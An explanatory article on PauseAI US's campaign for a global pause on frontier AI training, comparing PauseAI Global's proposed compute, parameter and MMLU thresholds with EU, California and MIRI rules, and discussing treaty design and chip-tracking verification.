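# The policy platform of PauseAI US: a pause on frontier AI training, compute thresholds and licensing

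## PauseAI US and what it means by a pause

PauseAI US is an American nonprofit that campaigns for an international treaty to pause the development of the most capable AI systems until developers can build them safely. Holly Elmore, its founder and executive director, holds a Harvard doctorate in evolutionary biology and previously worked on wild animal welfare at a think tank. The platform centres on a single demand, the pause, which Elmore has deliberately kept short. PauseAI Global, a legally separate organisation, has a much longer policy text with numerical limits on AI models and a plan for an international agency.

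### Founding and relation to PauseAI Global

Both organisations grew out of *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published on 22 March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology. The institute called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter's web page now shows 31,810 signatures. According to Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026), Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023 and took the name from the letter.

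Elmore had known about the risks of AI for about ten years through effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to decide how to do the most good, but she began to work on them only in April 2023, after the letter. She said in early 2024, in The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, that people who worked on AI safety had long assumed that the public would not understand the danger and that politicians would think anyone who raised it was crazy. Polls taken after the letter found wide support for regulating AI, which persuaded her to campaign publicly. She expected her colleagues to do the same, but they were less keen than she had hoped, so she set up PauseAI US herself.

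When PauseAI US was raising money for 2025, Elmore told a donor that it is legally separate from PauseAI Global because it lobbies and has to follow American lobbying law closely. She described PauseAI Global as an incubator for national organisations, with a stronger online community but, at that time, no full-time employees. PauseAI US had three, and a dedicated lobbyist. PauseAI Global also distinguishes between the two groups. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a 2026 appeal for funds, Da Rui and Fournes note that PauseAI US has its own leadership and approach.

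Outsiders still treat PauseAI US and PauseAI Global as one organisation. In WXXI's *The movement to head off an AI catastrophe* (2026), a public television interview with Elmore, the host said her organisation had branches in Europe. Elmore herself did not always distinguish the two at first. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Holly Elmore on Pausing AI, Hardware Overhang, Safety Research, and Protesting* (2024), she spoke as a representative of "PauseAI". A clause in PauseAI Global's proposal is therefore evidence of PauseAI US's position only where Elmore or her organisation has adopted it.

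### Some technical terms

Companies produce an AI model in a training run, in which a program works through a large body of data and gradually adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to improve its predictions. Engineers measure the size of a run in FLOP, a count of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. A common rule of thumb for language models is six operations per parameter for each word fragment in the data, so training a model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion fragments takes about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. "Compute" means both this computation and the chips that perform it. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time.

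### What the pause would cover

Elmore told The Inside View that by a pause she means an indefinite, global halt to developing AI more advanced than what already exists. By more advanced, she meant AI whose training takes significantly more resources. On the Future of Life Institute podcast that February, she said the pause would cover frontier models that cost tens or perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars to train. Work on AI safety and general work on hardware and software would continue, although she added that she was not committed to exempting those areas.

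These are different rules. What a ban on anything beyond existing systems would prohibit depends on when it starts. In early 2024 the limit would have been near GPT-4, and Elmore regretted that governments had not agreed on a cap around that level at the British AI safety summit the previous November. The same ban starting in December 2026 would leave in place every model that companies have finished since. The effect of a dollar limit also changes over time, because the same sum buys a more capable model as training gets cheaper.

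The 2023 letter made a more modest request. The Future of Life Institute addressed it to companies, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium only if the companies did not stop quickly. Developers and outside experts would spend the six months writing shared safety protocols. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023), the institute conceded that the whole programme would take longer than that. It suggested that a limit on training computation could define "more powerful than GPT-4", since computation is a good proxy for a model's power. It also responded to fears that other countries would catch up by saying that six months is too short for that.

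Elmore cannot use that answer, because an indefinite pause in one country gives the others as long as they need. Her proposal therefore depends far more on the pause being global than the letter's does.

### The dispute over a surgical pause

Some people who accept that a pause may be necessary would let developers continue until models are as useful as possible for safety research, then stop just before models become dangerous. Elmore credits the blogger Scott Alexander with naming this a "surgical pause". The main argument for it, as the Future of Life Institute's host put it to her, is that safety researchers need advanced models to test their methods on, and that the theoretical work the Machine Intelligence Research Institute did before such models existed had disappointed even the people doing it.

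Elmore compared the plan to pause at the last moment with braking right before a cliff. She told The Inside View that nobody knows where the cliff is, and that anyone who did would already have solved much of the safety problem. Governments are also slow, so campaigners have to ask for a pause well before it is needed. On the Future of Life Institute podcast, she argued that stopping well short of the danger would also help with enforcement, because a rule-breaker would have a long way to go alone. If countries stopped at the edge, someone who gathered a modest amount of spare computing power might get across.

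She was less persuasive on the research claim. She said she was no expert and spent much of her answer on motives, saying that the companies make billions from building large models and that their safety staff enjoy the work. Her better point was that researchers still have plenty to study in small models, which they do not yet understand. If they ran out of things to study there, she could imagine an international project building the next model for research alone.

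The cliff argument is a strong objection to timing a pause precisely. It also weakens the case for a pause today, because if nobody knows where the danger begins, nobody can promise that stopping now leaves a margin. Elmore acknowledged this in 2024, saying that if the world were very close to a dangerous model, monitoring the leading developers more closely might be wiser than trying to enforce a pause. She concluded that the pause should start as soon as possible. Companies have trained far stronger models in the nearly three years since, so whatever margin existed then is smaller now.

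### Who has to prove what, and when the pause ends

Elmore does not name a condition that would end the pause. She thinks the people who build a dangerous technology should have to prove its safety to everyone it might harm, and that campaigners should not have to give companies criteria for resuming. She drops the six-month term in the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter but keeps its test, that developers should build powerful systems only once there is confidence that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable.

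Her organisation, PauseAI US, words its test for ending a pause in more than one way. It tells prospective volunteers, "Don't build powerful AI systems until we know how to keep them safe." In *Holly Elmore*, a profile page from the Future of Life Institute, Elmore asks for representative oversight as well as safety. She told the institute's podcast that she would feel much better about going ahead if humanity, having tried every other way to answer the safety question, voted in a truly representative ballot to take the risk. Such a vote would permit development without proof that it was safe. She was giving a personal preference, but it leaves open whether a technical finding or a political decision would end the pause.

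The pause may also never end. Elmore said in the same interview that researchers might discover that nobody can make such systems safe in advance, and that she was willing to spend perhaps a century finding out. When Alexander sorted the positions in the pause debate, she asked him to put her under "stop". She still held this view in March 2026, when she told WXXI that if assurances prove impossible, "we shouldn't go ahead".

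It is unclear what evidence would meet this standard. Elmore thinks people trust companies' current tests of their models far too much, and she has not described a test that would satisfy her. Until such a test exists, the standard amounts to a ban on larger models.

Another worry is that such a ban might outlast the reasons for it. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks a very long stop is unlikely because people will not forget about a technology as valuable as AI's supporters believe it to be. That is plausible, but the precedents are mixed. Biologists halted some experiments with recombinant DNA and resumed them under rules from the 1975 Asilomar conference, an example the Future of Life Institute often cites. Human cloning, which the institute also lists among the technologies society has paused, has stayed off limits for decades.

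### One demand instead of a detailed policy

In 2024, Elmore held that a call for a pause was a demand for an outcome, and that she did not have to supply the exact policy. The outcome was that nobody would develop dangerous capabilities before people could mitigate the danger. On the Future of Life Institute podcast, she usually gave the example of a limit on compute, because advanced chips come through a narrow supply chain and governments could monitor them somewhat as they monitor nuclear material. She was also open to other means, such as a law that made training data so expensive that large language models stopped being worth building, although she would not promote one because it would hide the real reason for stopping. She mentioned two more to The Inside View: licences for all hardware, and a limit on model capabilities, such as the ability to run a town autonomously. She keeps a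 mental ranking of these compromises but seldom discusses it, because listeners then think she advocates whichever one she has just described.

PauseAI US tells donors that most of its effect will probably come from moving the Overton window, the range of policies that the public and politicians take seriously, so that milder safety measures become easier to pass. It would count strong regulation as a lesser success than a pause.

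PauseAI Global is even less attached to the pause itself. Da Rui and Fournes call it "an instrument, not our end goal" and say they would back a better way to prevent catastrophe if one appeared. They campaign for a pause anyway because they think a movement needs one clear demand and cannot rally behind a hedged set of options.

A volunteer can explain the demand to "Pause AI" in a sentence, and it does not go out of date when engineers change how they train models. People who fear extinction and people who fear for their jobs can join the same campaign, which is the coalition Elmore wants. But the demand is hard to apply. The host of The Inside View said his engineer friends ask which chips would need a licence, how many they could still buy, and whether they could share them over the internet or release their models openly. A lawmaker cannot get the answers from "Pause AI". The slogan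 also does not help anyone tell a good compromise from a poor one. Elmore said she would be very happy with a measure that merely slowed development, which covers almost anything from a reporting rule with heavy paperwork to a near-total halt.

### The overhang objection

The most common technical objection is that a pause would store up progress and then release it all at once. While large training runs are on hold, manufacturers keep making more and better chips, people keep collecting data, and researchers keep finding algorithms that get more out of each chip. None of this goes into a frontier model, so a gap, known in the field as an overhang, opens between the best model that exists and the best one that somebody could build. When the pause ends, or somebody breaks it, a developer can close the gap in a single run. What researchers learned from the older models may then be a poor guide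 to the new one, and the pause itself could produce a system that nobody can control.

Elmore replies that the inputs would not keep growing at the old rate. She told the Future of Life Institute podcast that data centres are the main buyers of the most advanced chips, and that manufacturers would not stockpile chips nobody was buying. In her view, engineers would take other jobs and AI companies would lose funding. She cited the research group AI Impacts, which by her account looked for overhangs in other technologies and found none, though she admitted that good evidence is hard to find. She also complained that the objection leaves out everything else that could happen during a pause, such as safety research and new laws.

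She conceded more about algorithms, telling The Inside View that their continued improvement was the most serious technical objection to a pause and would make any limit on compute harder to enforce. She said legislation should therefore provide for monitoring algorithms too, but did not explain how a government would do it.

Elmore's reply is strongest for a short pause, but she wants an indefinite one. Suppose, hypothetically, that the chips available for one training run double every year, and that better algorithms also double what each chip can achieve every year. Effective computing power then grows fourfold a year, and a five-year pause that slowed neither would end in a roughly thousandfold jump. If the pause froze the supply of chips and halved the pace of algorithmic progress, so that what each chip can achieve doubled only every two years, the jump would be less than sixfold. That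 large reduction supports Elmore against anyone who assumes that nothing would slow down. But after twenty years at the slower pace, the jump would again be about a thousandfold. The longer the pause lasts, the more she has to rely on her other point, that safety researchers would use the time well.

The forecast about chips has its own weakness, because companies also use data centre chips to run finished models for customers, which a pause on training would still allow. Demand would fall, but probably by much less than Elmore suggested when she joked that there are only so many Pixar movies to render. By 2026 she was talking to WXXI about limiting chip production and perhaps tracking existing chips. Such limits would address the hardware part of the overhang by law instead of relying on a fall in demand. They would also end the exemption for general hardware work that she had described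 two years earlier.

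## Which training runs would be stopped or need a licence

PauseAI US wants governments to regulate the chips needed for the most powerful AI, pause training runs above a threshold of computing power, and cooperate so that no company or country builds unsafe AI. It tells prospective volunteers that people could keep enjoying the safe systems "below the Pause threshold", but does not say where that threshold lies. A low threshold would affect university departments and hobbyists as well as the handful of companies affected by a high one.

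The numbers come from PauseAI Global's proposal. PauseAI Global has withdrawn its endorsement of PauseAI US, in a post titled *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*. Still, the proposal makes the call for a pause specific enough that a regulator could try to apply it, and it shows what PauseAI US would have to decide if it wrote its own rule.

### The approval level and the ban

In the version dated 9 October 2024, PauseAI (2024) asked for an international agency that would approve new training runs for models "above a certain size (e.g. 1 billion parameters)". This is licensing, and the "e.g." makes the figure an illustration. At a higher level the rule becomes a ban with one exit: developers may train general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 only if someone can guarantee their safety. A model counts as more powerful than GPT-4 if it meets any one of three tests:

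- it has more than 10¹² (a trillion) parameters
- its training takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP
- its developers expect its capabilities to exceed GPT-4's

The third test is there because small models can also be dangerous. PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* explains that better data, training methods and ways of running a finished model can make them so. The same article defends having an approval route because researchers could learn from bigger systems where they can assure their safety. But the proposal has no criteria for approving runs between the two levels, so the developer of a 5-billion-parameter model would know that she needs permission but not what she has to demonstrate to get it.

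Releasing a model would need a separate approval. PauseAI's *4 Levels of AI safety regulation* divides AI development into four stages that governments can regulate in different ways: hardware and algorithms, training, deployment and use. At the deployment stage, PauseAI Global wants independent testers to look for dangerous capabilities and the agency to allow a release only if the model has none. The list of such capabilities could grow, and PauseAI Global warns against relying on tests alone. It sets no minimum model size for this requirement, which, read literally, covers every released model, including those small enough to train without approval.

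Narrow AI, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer, is exempt from the ban. PauseAI Global deliberately left "narrow" undefined because companies would have strong incentives to stretch any definition, and it relies on the three tests instead. That worry is reasonable, but two of the tests measure only size, and a very large weather model could exceed their limits without being general in any ordinary sense. The exemption is also part of the ban, not the approval rule, so a tumour-detection model with 2 billion parameters might still need a licence.

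### From "more powerful than GPT-4" to an exam score

PauseAI Global seems to have relied at first on a threshold for model size alone, in what looks like an earlier wording of its article on the risks of a pause. The October 2024 version has the three tests and the phrase "more powerful than GPT-4", which the Future of Life Institute had used in its 2023 open letter.

A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, meant to stop models more powerful than GPT-4, would probably have stopped GPT-4 as well. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's training compute, but the research group Epoch AI estimates it at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button* puts the hardware at 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips, each of which can perform at most about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in the number format commonly used for training. If the chips averaged a third of that, they would have passed 10²⁵ FLOP in about 45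 days.

Four months later, in the version of 4 February 2025, PauseAI (2025) dropped GPT-4 from the text. It demands a "temporary pause" on training "the most powerful general AI systems", and the third test is now an expected score above 86% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The other two tests stayed the same. OpenAI had reported a score of 86.4% for GPT-4, so the new threshold is about the same as the old one.

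A numerical threshold is easier to enforce than a comparison with one company's product. But MMLU measures exam knowledge, and PauseAI Global says it wants to restrict models that can manipulate people, plan strategically and write code. A model could be very good at all three without scoring very high on MMLU.

The result also depends on the testing method. In December 2023, Google reported two scores for its Gemini Ultra model: 83.7% with the usual method, which provides five sample questions, and 90.0% when the model reasoned step by step and combined 32 attempts. Only the second score is over the limit, and the proposal does not specify which method to use.

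Another change looks like a drafting mistake. In October 2024, the tests defined "more powerful than GPT-4", and the ban covered only systems that were also general. In February 2025, the tests define "general AI models" instead. A very large weather model would therefore count as general, even though the same paragraph exempts narrow systems. Only the MMLU test distinguishes general systems from narrow ones, because a weather model cannot answer exam questions on law and history.

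### Applying the tests to actual models

The rule of six operations per parameter for each token (a word fragment) gives a rough idea of where a run would fall. Take a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens:

6 × 10⁹ × (2 × 10¹⁰) = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP

That is about 80,000 times less than the compute limit for the ban. A single A100 running at a third of its peak speed would finish the run in two weeks. Yet the model is right at the licensing threshold, and a slightly larger one would need an international agency's approval. The largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters and would also have needed approval.

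Parameter count is a poor measure for this purpose because it leaves out the amount of training data. A developer who trained a model with 900 million parameters on 10 trillion tokens would use 5.4 × 10²² FLOP, 450 times as much as in the first example, but would need no licence. A licensing threshold set in FLOP would avoid this problem.

DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released in December 2024, shows how the ban would work on a strong model. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, a design called a mixture of experts. Only the active ones count towards the computation. With 14.8 trillion tokens, the main training run comes to:

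6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepSeek's model used a third of the compute limit and has fewer than a trillion parameters, but the MMLU score of 88.5% that DeepSeek reported would be enough to bring it under the ban. Under the October 2024 wording, an official would have had to decide whether DeepSeek expected the model to exceed GPT-4.

For models that use all their parameters on every token, the trillion-parameter test adds very little. A model of that size would reach 10²⁵ FLOP after fewer than 1.7 trillion tokens, far less data than developers now use. The test matters mainly for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, and the proposal doesn't say which parameters to count. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has slightly more than a trillion parameters in total and 32 billion active, so it exceeds the limit only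 if total parameters are counted.

The compute figure also needs a definition. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law review article, notes that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. It explains that most estimates cover only the final run of basic training, while the EU's AI Act also counts later fine-tuning and the production of artificial training data. PauseAI Global describes the compute it would count only as "used for training". If a regulator counted each run separately, a company could stay under the threshold by training a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, stopping, and then training it further with the same amount.

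The MMLU test raises a different problem because it applies to a score that nobody has measured yet. More compute lowers a model's prediction error fairly smoothly, but its abilities sometimes jump, and PauseAI Global admits that this makes a limit on capabilities "tricky". The proposal requires oversight during training, which might reveal the trend in time to stop the run. But if a developer honestly forecasts 84% and the finished model scores 87%, the proposal does not specify whether the developer has broken the rule or what happens to the model.

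### A ban compared with existing thresholds

The EU and California already use compute thresholds, but for much milder rules, and neither stops a training run because of its size. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. The provider must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The developer must report critical safety incidents and, if it is a large enough company, publish a safety framework.

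Some campaigners want the ban to start at a lower compute threshold than PauseAI Global does. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests monitoring training runs from 10²² FLOP and setting a strict upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. A related draft treaty, *Article IV*, would let anyone train below 10²² FLOP without approval. It would also let a two-thirds majority of the agency's council exempt activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

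| Compute threshold | Where it comes from | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | MIRI | Monitoring |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | MIRI | Ban |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | PauseAI Global, February 2025 | Ban unless safety is guaranteed |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act | Notification, testing, risk reduction and incident reports |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | California's SB 53 | Incident reports and, for large developers, a published safety framework |

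The 1-billion-parameter model in the first example would need no oversight under MIRI's limits but would be right at PauseAI Global's threshold for a licence. DeepSeek-V3's training compute alone would put it above MIRI's threshold for a ban. MIRI's scheme is stricter than PauseAI Global's on large training runs and more lenient on small ones. It is also easier to apply because both of its thresholds use the same unit.

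Most arguments for compute thresholds assume that crossing one leads to a closer look. The law review article recommends them as a filter, and *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (2024) calls them a starting point for further scrutiny. Models need that scrutiny because thresholds misclassify some of them. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) warns that a threshold can miss small models with harmful abilities and swamp evaluators with large harmless ones. The Forum is an industry body whose members would be hit hardest by a ban, but the point holds. A reporting rule would only require the developer of a harmless large model to do some paperwork, whereas a ban would stop the developer from training it.

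Supporters of a ban can answer that closer scrutiny is itself unreliable. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) argues that tests for dangerous abilities cannot find failures that nobody has thought of, so a crude limit applied before training is safer. Its co-authors include Joep Meindertsma, the founder of PauseAI Global. This is a fair argument for stopping early, but it does not show that 10²⁵ is the right threshold. Experts who took part in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) were divided on what role compute thresholds should play.

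Others would define the limit differently. *AI breakout time*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues for basing it on how long a skilled team would need to break out of the pause. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* favours a maximum level of risk, for example less than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, as measured by outside assessors. A risk limit is closer to the purpose of a pause, but the AI Futures Project concedes that it would take longer to prepare and might be hard to carry out competently. Nobody can yet measure a 1% risk as reliably as a regulator can count FLOP.

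### Why fixed limits go out of date

According to research cited in the law review article, improvements in language model algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months. If that continued, a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP to train would take about 6 × 10²³ three years later, which is under both MIRI's and PauseAI Global's limits. DeepSeek-V3, for example, beat GPT-4's MMLU score with roughly a sixth of GPT-4's estimated compute. Limits on parameter count also become less effective as algorithms improve. PauseAI Global itself cites ALBERT, an early language model that outperformed its predecessor BERT with 18 times fewer parameters.

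Developers can also improve a model's performance after training. Tan, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that PauseAI began when progress came from bigger training runs, whereas gains increasingly come from the computation a model uses while answering. A limit on training does not prevent those gains. The MMLU test might help if the examiners let a model reason at length, but existing models would stay on the market and keep improving.

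Because meeting any one test is enough for a run to be banned, better algorithms would not create a loophole in the written rule. Increasingly strong models could be trained below the compute threshold, but the MMLU test would still cover them. The number of banned runs would therefore grow. In early 2023, a score of 86% on MMLU took one of the largest training runs in the world. In 2026, many models nowhere near the frontier reach it, and in time a small company or a university might be able to train one. A rule that at first applied to a few huge data centres would then apply to thousands of ordinary chip users, who would be much harder for inspectors to monitor.

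Other schemes include ways to revise their compute thresholds. The European Commission can update its threshold without a new law. In MIRI's *Summary* of its agreement, a technical body updates the FLOP limits, and its director can make emergency changes that last up to thirty days without the executive council's approval. PauseAI Global expects its list of dangerous capabilities to change, but neither the October 2024 nor the February 2025 version has a procedure for changing the three tests.

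Al Ramiah, Meindertsma and their colleagues propose that a panel of experts meet regularly and lower the compute limit whenever a model reaches a given level on a broad set of tests with less compute than before. With GPT-4 as the baseline, DeepSeek-V3 would have lowered a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP to about 1.6 × 10²⁴. They also want a substantial safety margin, because such tests are still imprecise. This method avoids having to predict a model's score before training. However, the proposal is inconsistent, because it rejects capability tests as a trigger for the pause but would still use them to adjust the compute limit. The panel would also learn about a more efficient technique only after somebody had used it.

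### Limits on publishing algorithms and on better hardware

PauseAI Global proposes slowing the progress that makes the limits go out of date. It expects people will eventually be able to train a potentially superintelligent model for a few thousand dollars, perhaps on consumer hardware. In both versions it therefore suggests limiting the publication of more efficient training algorithms and of methods that get more out of finished models. It also suggests limiting advances in chip design, in lithography (the process that prints circuits onto silicon), and in newer technologies such as photonic chips and quantum computers. These are long-term policies that governments "should consider" and are not among the treaty measures.

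Two trends lend the forecast some support. PauseAI Global cites a trend in which chip performance per dollar doubles every two and a half years, which makes it sixteen times higher after a decade. Algorithms that double in efficiency every nine months improve about ten-thousandfold over the same period. If both trends held for ten years, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $600. It would cost about $10,000 if only hardware were frozen, and about $6 million if only algorithms were. A pause would probably slow algorithmic research anyway, since much of it depends on large experiments, but the comparison suggests that controls on algorithms would matter far more than controls on hardware.

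They are also much harder to enforce, as PauseAI Global admits, because officials can trace a shipment of chips more easily than a piece of software. The proposal compares the ban on publication with bans on illegal pornography, and *Building the Pause Button* specifies that this means child sexual abuse material, which is illegal to make, share or possess. The comparison is weak because a police officer can recognise such an image, while the importance of a dangerous algorithm may take years to emerge. PauseAI Global's main example is the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Google's researchers presented it in 2017 mainly as a better way to translate text, and a censor at the time would have had little reason to stop them.

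By its 5 April 2026 version, PauseAI (2026) cited biosecurity, where it says limits on publishing dangerous research have worked "quite effectively". This is a better comparison, because biologists also have to judge whether a finding is dangerous before they share it. But these limits have a mixed record. In 2011 an American advisory board asked two research groups to withhold details of experiments that made bird flu spread between ferrets. A few months later it recommended publishing one paper in full and most of the other, and journals published both in 2012.

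In the United States, such a rule would also have to comply with the First Amendment, which a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) protects computer source code. A ban on publication would not stop a company from privately using what it discovers. It could even favour the largest laboratories, which have the most unpublished methods, and deny outside researchers the chance to examine those methods. PauseAI Global's article on the risks of a pause goes further than this proposal and supports pausing "relevant algorithmic and runtime improvements". That would cover unpublished research too, but governments would have to supervise work that a few people can do on ordinary computers.

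Limits on hardware development are easier to enforce because few companies can make advanced chips. They would also affect many people who have nothing to do with frontier AI, since the same manufacturing advances improve phones, medical scanners and climate models. PauseAI US has not committed to such limits. It calls for regulating chips for the most powerful AI, which could mean tracking them or licensing their use without stopping engineers from making better ones.

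## The treaty, the international agency and oversight of chips

A national limit on training runs would achieve little if developers could move to a country without one. PauseAI Global therefore wants a treaty and an international agency that would enforce it mainly by tracking chips.

### The agency

PauseAI Global compares the agency to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether countries are diverting nuclear material to weapons. Besides approving training runs and releases, the new agency would hold regular meetings on the progress of safety research. The group says even a safe superintelligence would need "strong democratic control".

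The agency PauseAI Global proposes would be more powerful than the comparison with the IAEA suggests. The IAEA inspects sites, installs cameras, takes environmental samples and keeps accounts of nuclear material, but national regulators decide whether to license a reactor. PauseAI Global's agency would itself decide whether companies may train a model and whether they may release it. That makes it closer to a drug regulator with worldwide authority, which does not currently exist.

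The IAEA also appeals to people who do not want a pause. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, among those who have looked to it as a model. Elmore's model is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. She told the Future of Life Institute podcast that under it the nuclear powers stop others from acquiring weapons and share the civilian benefits of the technology. But she thought it might be "a little bit too light on enforcement for AI". It is harder to find out who is developing AI than who is developing nuclear weapons, and as algorithms improve, inspectors might have to monitor software too. Even a treaty with simple rules might therefore need an expert agency.

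The nuclear treaty also lets five countries keep their weapons for the time being, while the others promise never to build any. An AI treaty modeled on it would let the leading countries continue, and those are the countries Elmore most wants to stop. She was undecided about giving an international body a monopoly on further research, because she thought even a single developer would have reasons to rush.

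By April 2026, PauseAI Global was calling the body the AI Safety Agency and had added a safeguard that would let a "sufficiently large coalition" of countries veto the deployment of a safe superhuman system, including the instructions or values its developers give it. The veto makes "democratic control" somewhat more concrete, but "sufficiently large" could mean ten countries or a hundred.

### The route to a treaty

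Britain hosted the first AI safety summit in 2023, and by October 2024 governments had announced two more. PauseAI Global hoped at the time that the summits would produce a treaty signed by all UN member states, which would have let any of the 193 governments block it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members by the count of Al Ramiah and colleagues, but India, Israel and Pakistan, which all have nuclear weapons, never joined.

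By February 2025, after three summits, PauseAI Global had concluded that the summits were not producing anything legally binding. It now asked for a new way of making treaties, which would have to involve the United States and China, take less than the usual several years, and be "impervious to vetoes by any single country". It also said the process "needs buy-in from all countries".

These demands conflict because a treaty binds only the countries that join it, and requiring every country to join gives each one a veto. If the treaty cannot work without the United States and China, those two have a veto in any case. PauseAI Global could resolve the conflict by calling for a treaty that takes effect once enough important countries have joined, followed by pressure on the rest to join.

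PauseAI's *Theory of Change* cites the ban on CFCs, the gases that damaged the ozone layer. The treaty behind that ban, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, could take effect once eleven countries that accounted for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it. Members could tighten its limits by a two-thirds vote, and they had to restrict trade with countries that stayed out. Neither the October 2024 nor the February 2025 version of PauseAI's proposal has equivalent rules. The proposal also omits penalties, the agency's voting procedure and the terms on which a country could leave.

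The last omission could matter a great deal. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb three years later. A country that left an AI treaty might need much less time to resume frontier training, because its data centres would still be standing.

The gaps exist partly because PauseAI Global sees itself as a movement. Da Rui and Fournes want a treaty "with teeth" and a standing body to enforce it, but they leave most of the drafting to policy organisations such as MIRI. They see their own job as making it politically rewarding to sign and being ready when an event suddenly makes a treaty possible.

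Countries would have to agree on the treaty unusually quickly. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that the agreement creating the IAEA dates from 1956 and the separate Non-Proliferation Treaty from 1970, whereas PauseAI Global wants the rules and the agency in one treaty. Before talks on AI that the United States and China had planned for September 2026, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged both sides to discuss slowing development but warned against expecting a treaty.

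### What inspectors could detect

PauseAI Global lists nine ways to verify a pause but does not explain what each would detect. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides verification into three tasks: tracking new chips, checking how known data centres use their chips, and finding hidden chips.

New chips are the easiest to follow because so few companies can make them. The Dutch firm ASML alone makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all of the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to high-bandwidth memory, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make. Inspectors at a small number of factories could therefore count the chips, and location tracking would show whether each one reached the data centre that had declared it. Financial investigators could look for buyers hiding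 behind shell companies, and governments could halt production as a last resort.

Inspectors at a known data centre can count the chips and see how they are connected, but they need more evidence to find out what the chips are doing. Chips with built-in reporting could record how much computation they perform, and measurements of power use and network traffic could help distinguish a training run from the everyday use of finished models. Inspectors at AI developers could compare those records with the company's plans, and a whistleblower could reveal a run that managers had disguised or split up. Barnett (2026) suggests in *The Closing Window* that if none of this satisfies a rival government, a country could switch off its chips and let foreign inspectors confirm it. The country would then also lose the use of its existing AI.

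Hidden chips are the weak point in chip oversight. Epoch AI searched public sources for large sites only, and has located the data centres that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It could link 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, but Koopmanschap and Barten note that hundreds of thousands or even millions have no known owner. Governments could find more chips with tax records, informants and electricity data. Satellite images reliably show data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones.

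A site of that size could reach the limit of 10²⁵ FLOP in PauseAI Global's proposal in about five weeks. This assumes 10,000 H100s running at a third of their maximum speed, which is at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second each in the usual format for training. The resulting model would not necessarily be dangerous, since companies passed that limit years ago. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, would take the same site almost five years. A low limit therefore gives inspectors some room for error.

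Better algorithms would allow the same training to be done at a smaller site. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, after three years about 370 chips could do what had taken 10,000. Whistleblowers and purchase records would then matter more than satellites, but a small site also has fewer employees who might report it.

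### Building the Pause Button

The most complete plan for chip controls with a direct link to PauseAI Global is the 2025 paper that its founder, Joep Meindertsma, wrote with Al Ramiah and colleagues. The paper combines technical controls, which restrict what a chip can do; traceability controls, which record where it is and who uses it; and regulatory controls, which determine who may make or buy it.

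In a complete system, each chip would receive an identity at the factory, and a global registry would record every sale. Customs officers would compare shipments with the registry, and cloud companies would verify who was renting large amounts of computing power and for what purpose. Each chip would be licensed for a fixed number of operations and would then stop until an authority renewed the licence. To pause development, the authority would refuse renewals. A country that tampered with its chips would risk losing access to new ones. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare this system with taxation, in which a government writes the tax code, has employers withhold the money and later audits the accounts.

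Some of these controls already exist. The United States and the Netherlands restrict exports of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China. Banks have to verify their customers, and the US Commerce Department has proposed similar checks for foreign users of cloud computing. Many of the technical controls are much further off:

| Control | Time still needed, as estimated in 2025 | Main weakness |
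|---|---|---|
| Licences in a chip's firmware | Within a year | Well-funded owners could tamper with them or forge licences |
| Limits on connections between chips | Under a year | Developers can spread training over weakly connected sites |
| Encryption that locks a finished model | One to five years | The developer can still misuse the model internally |
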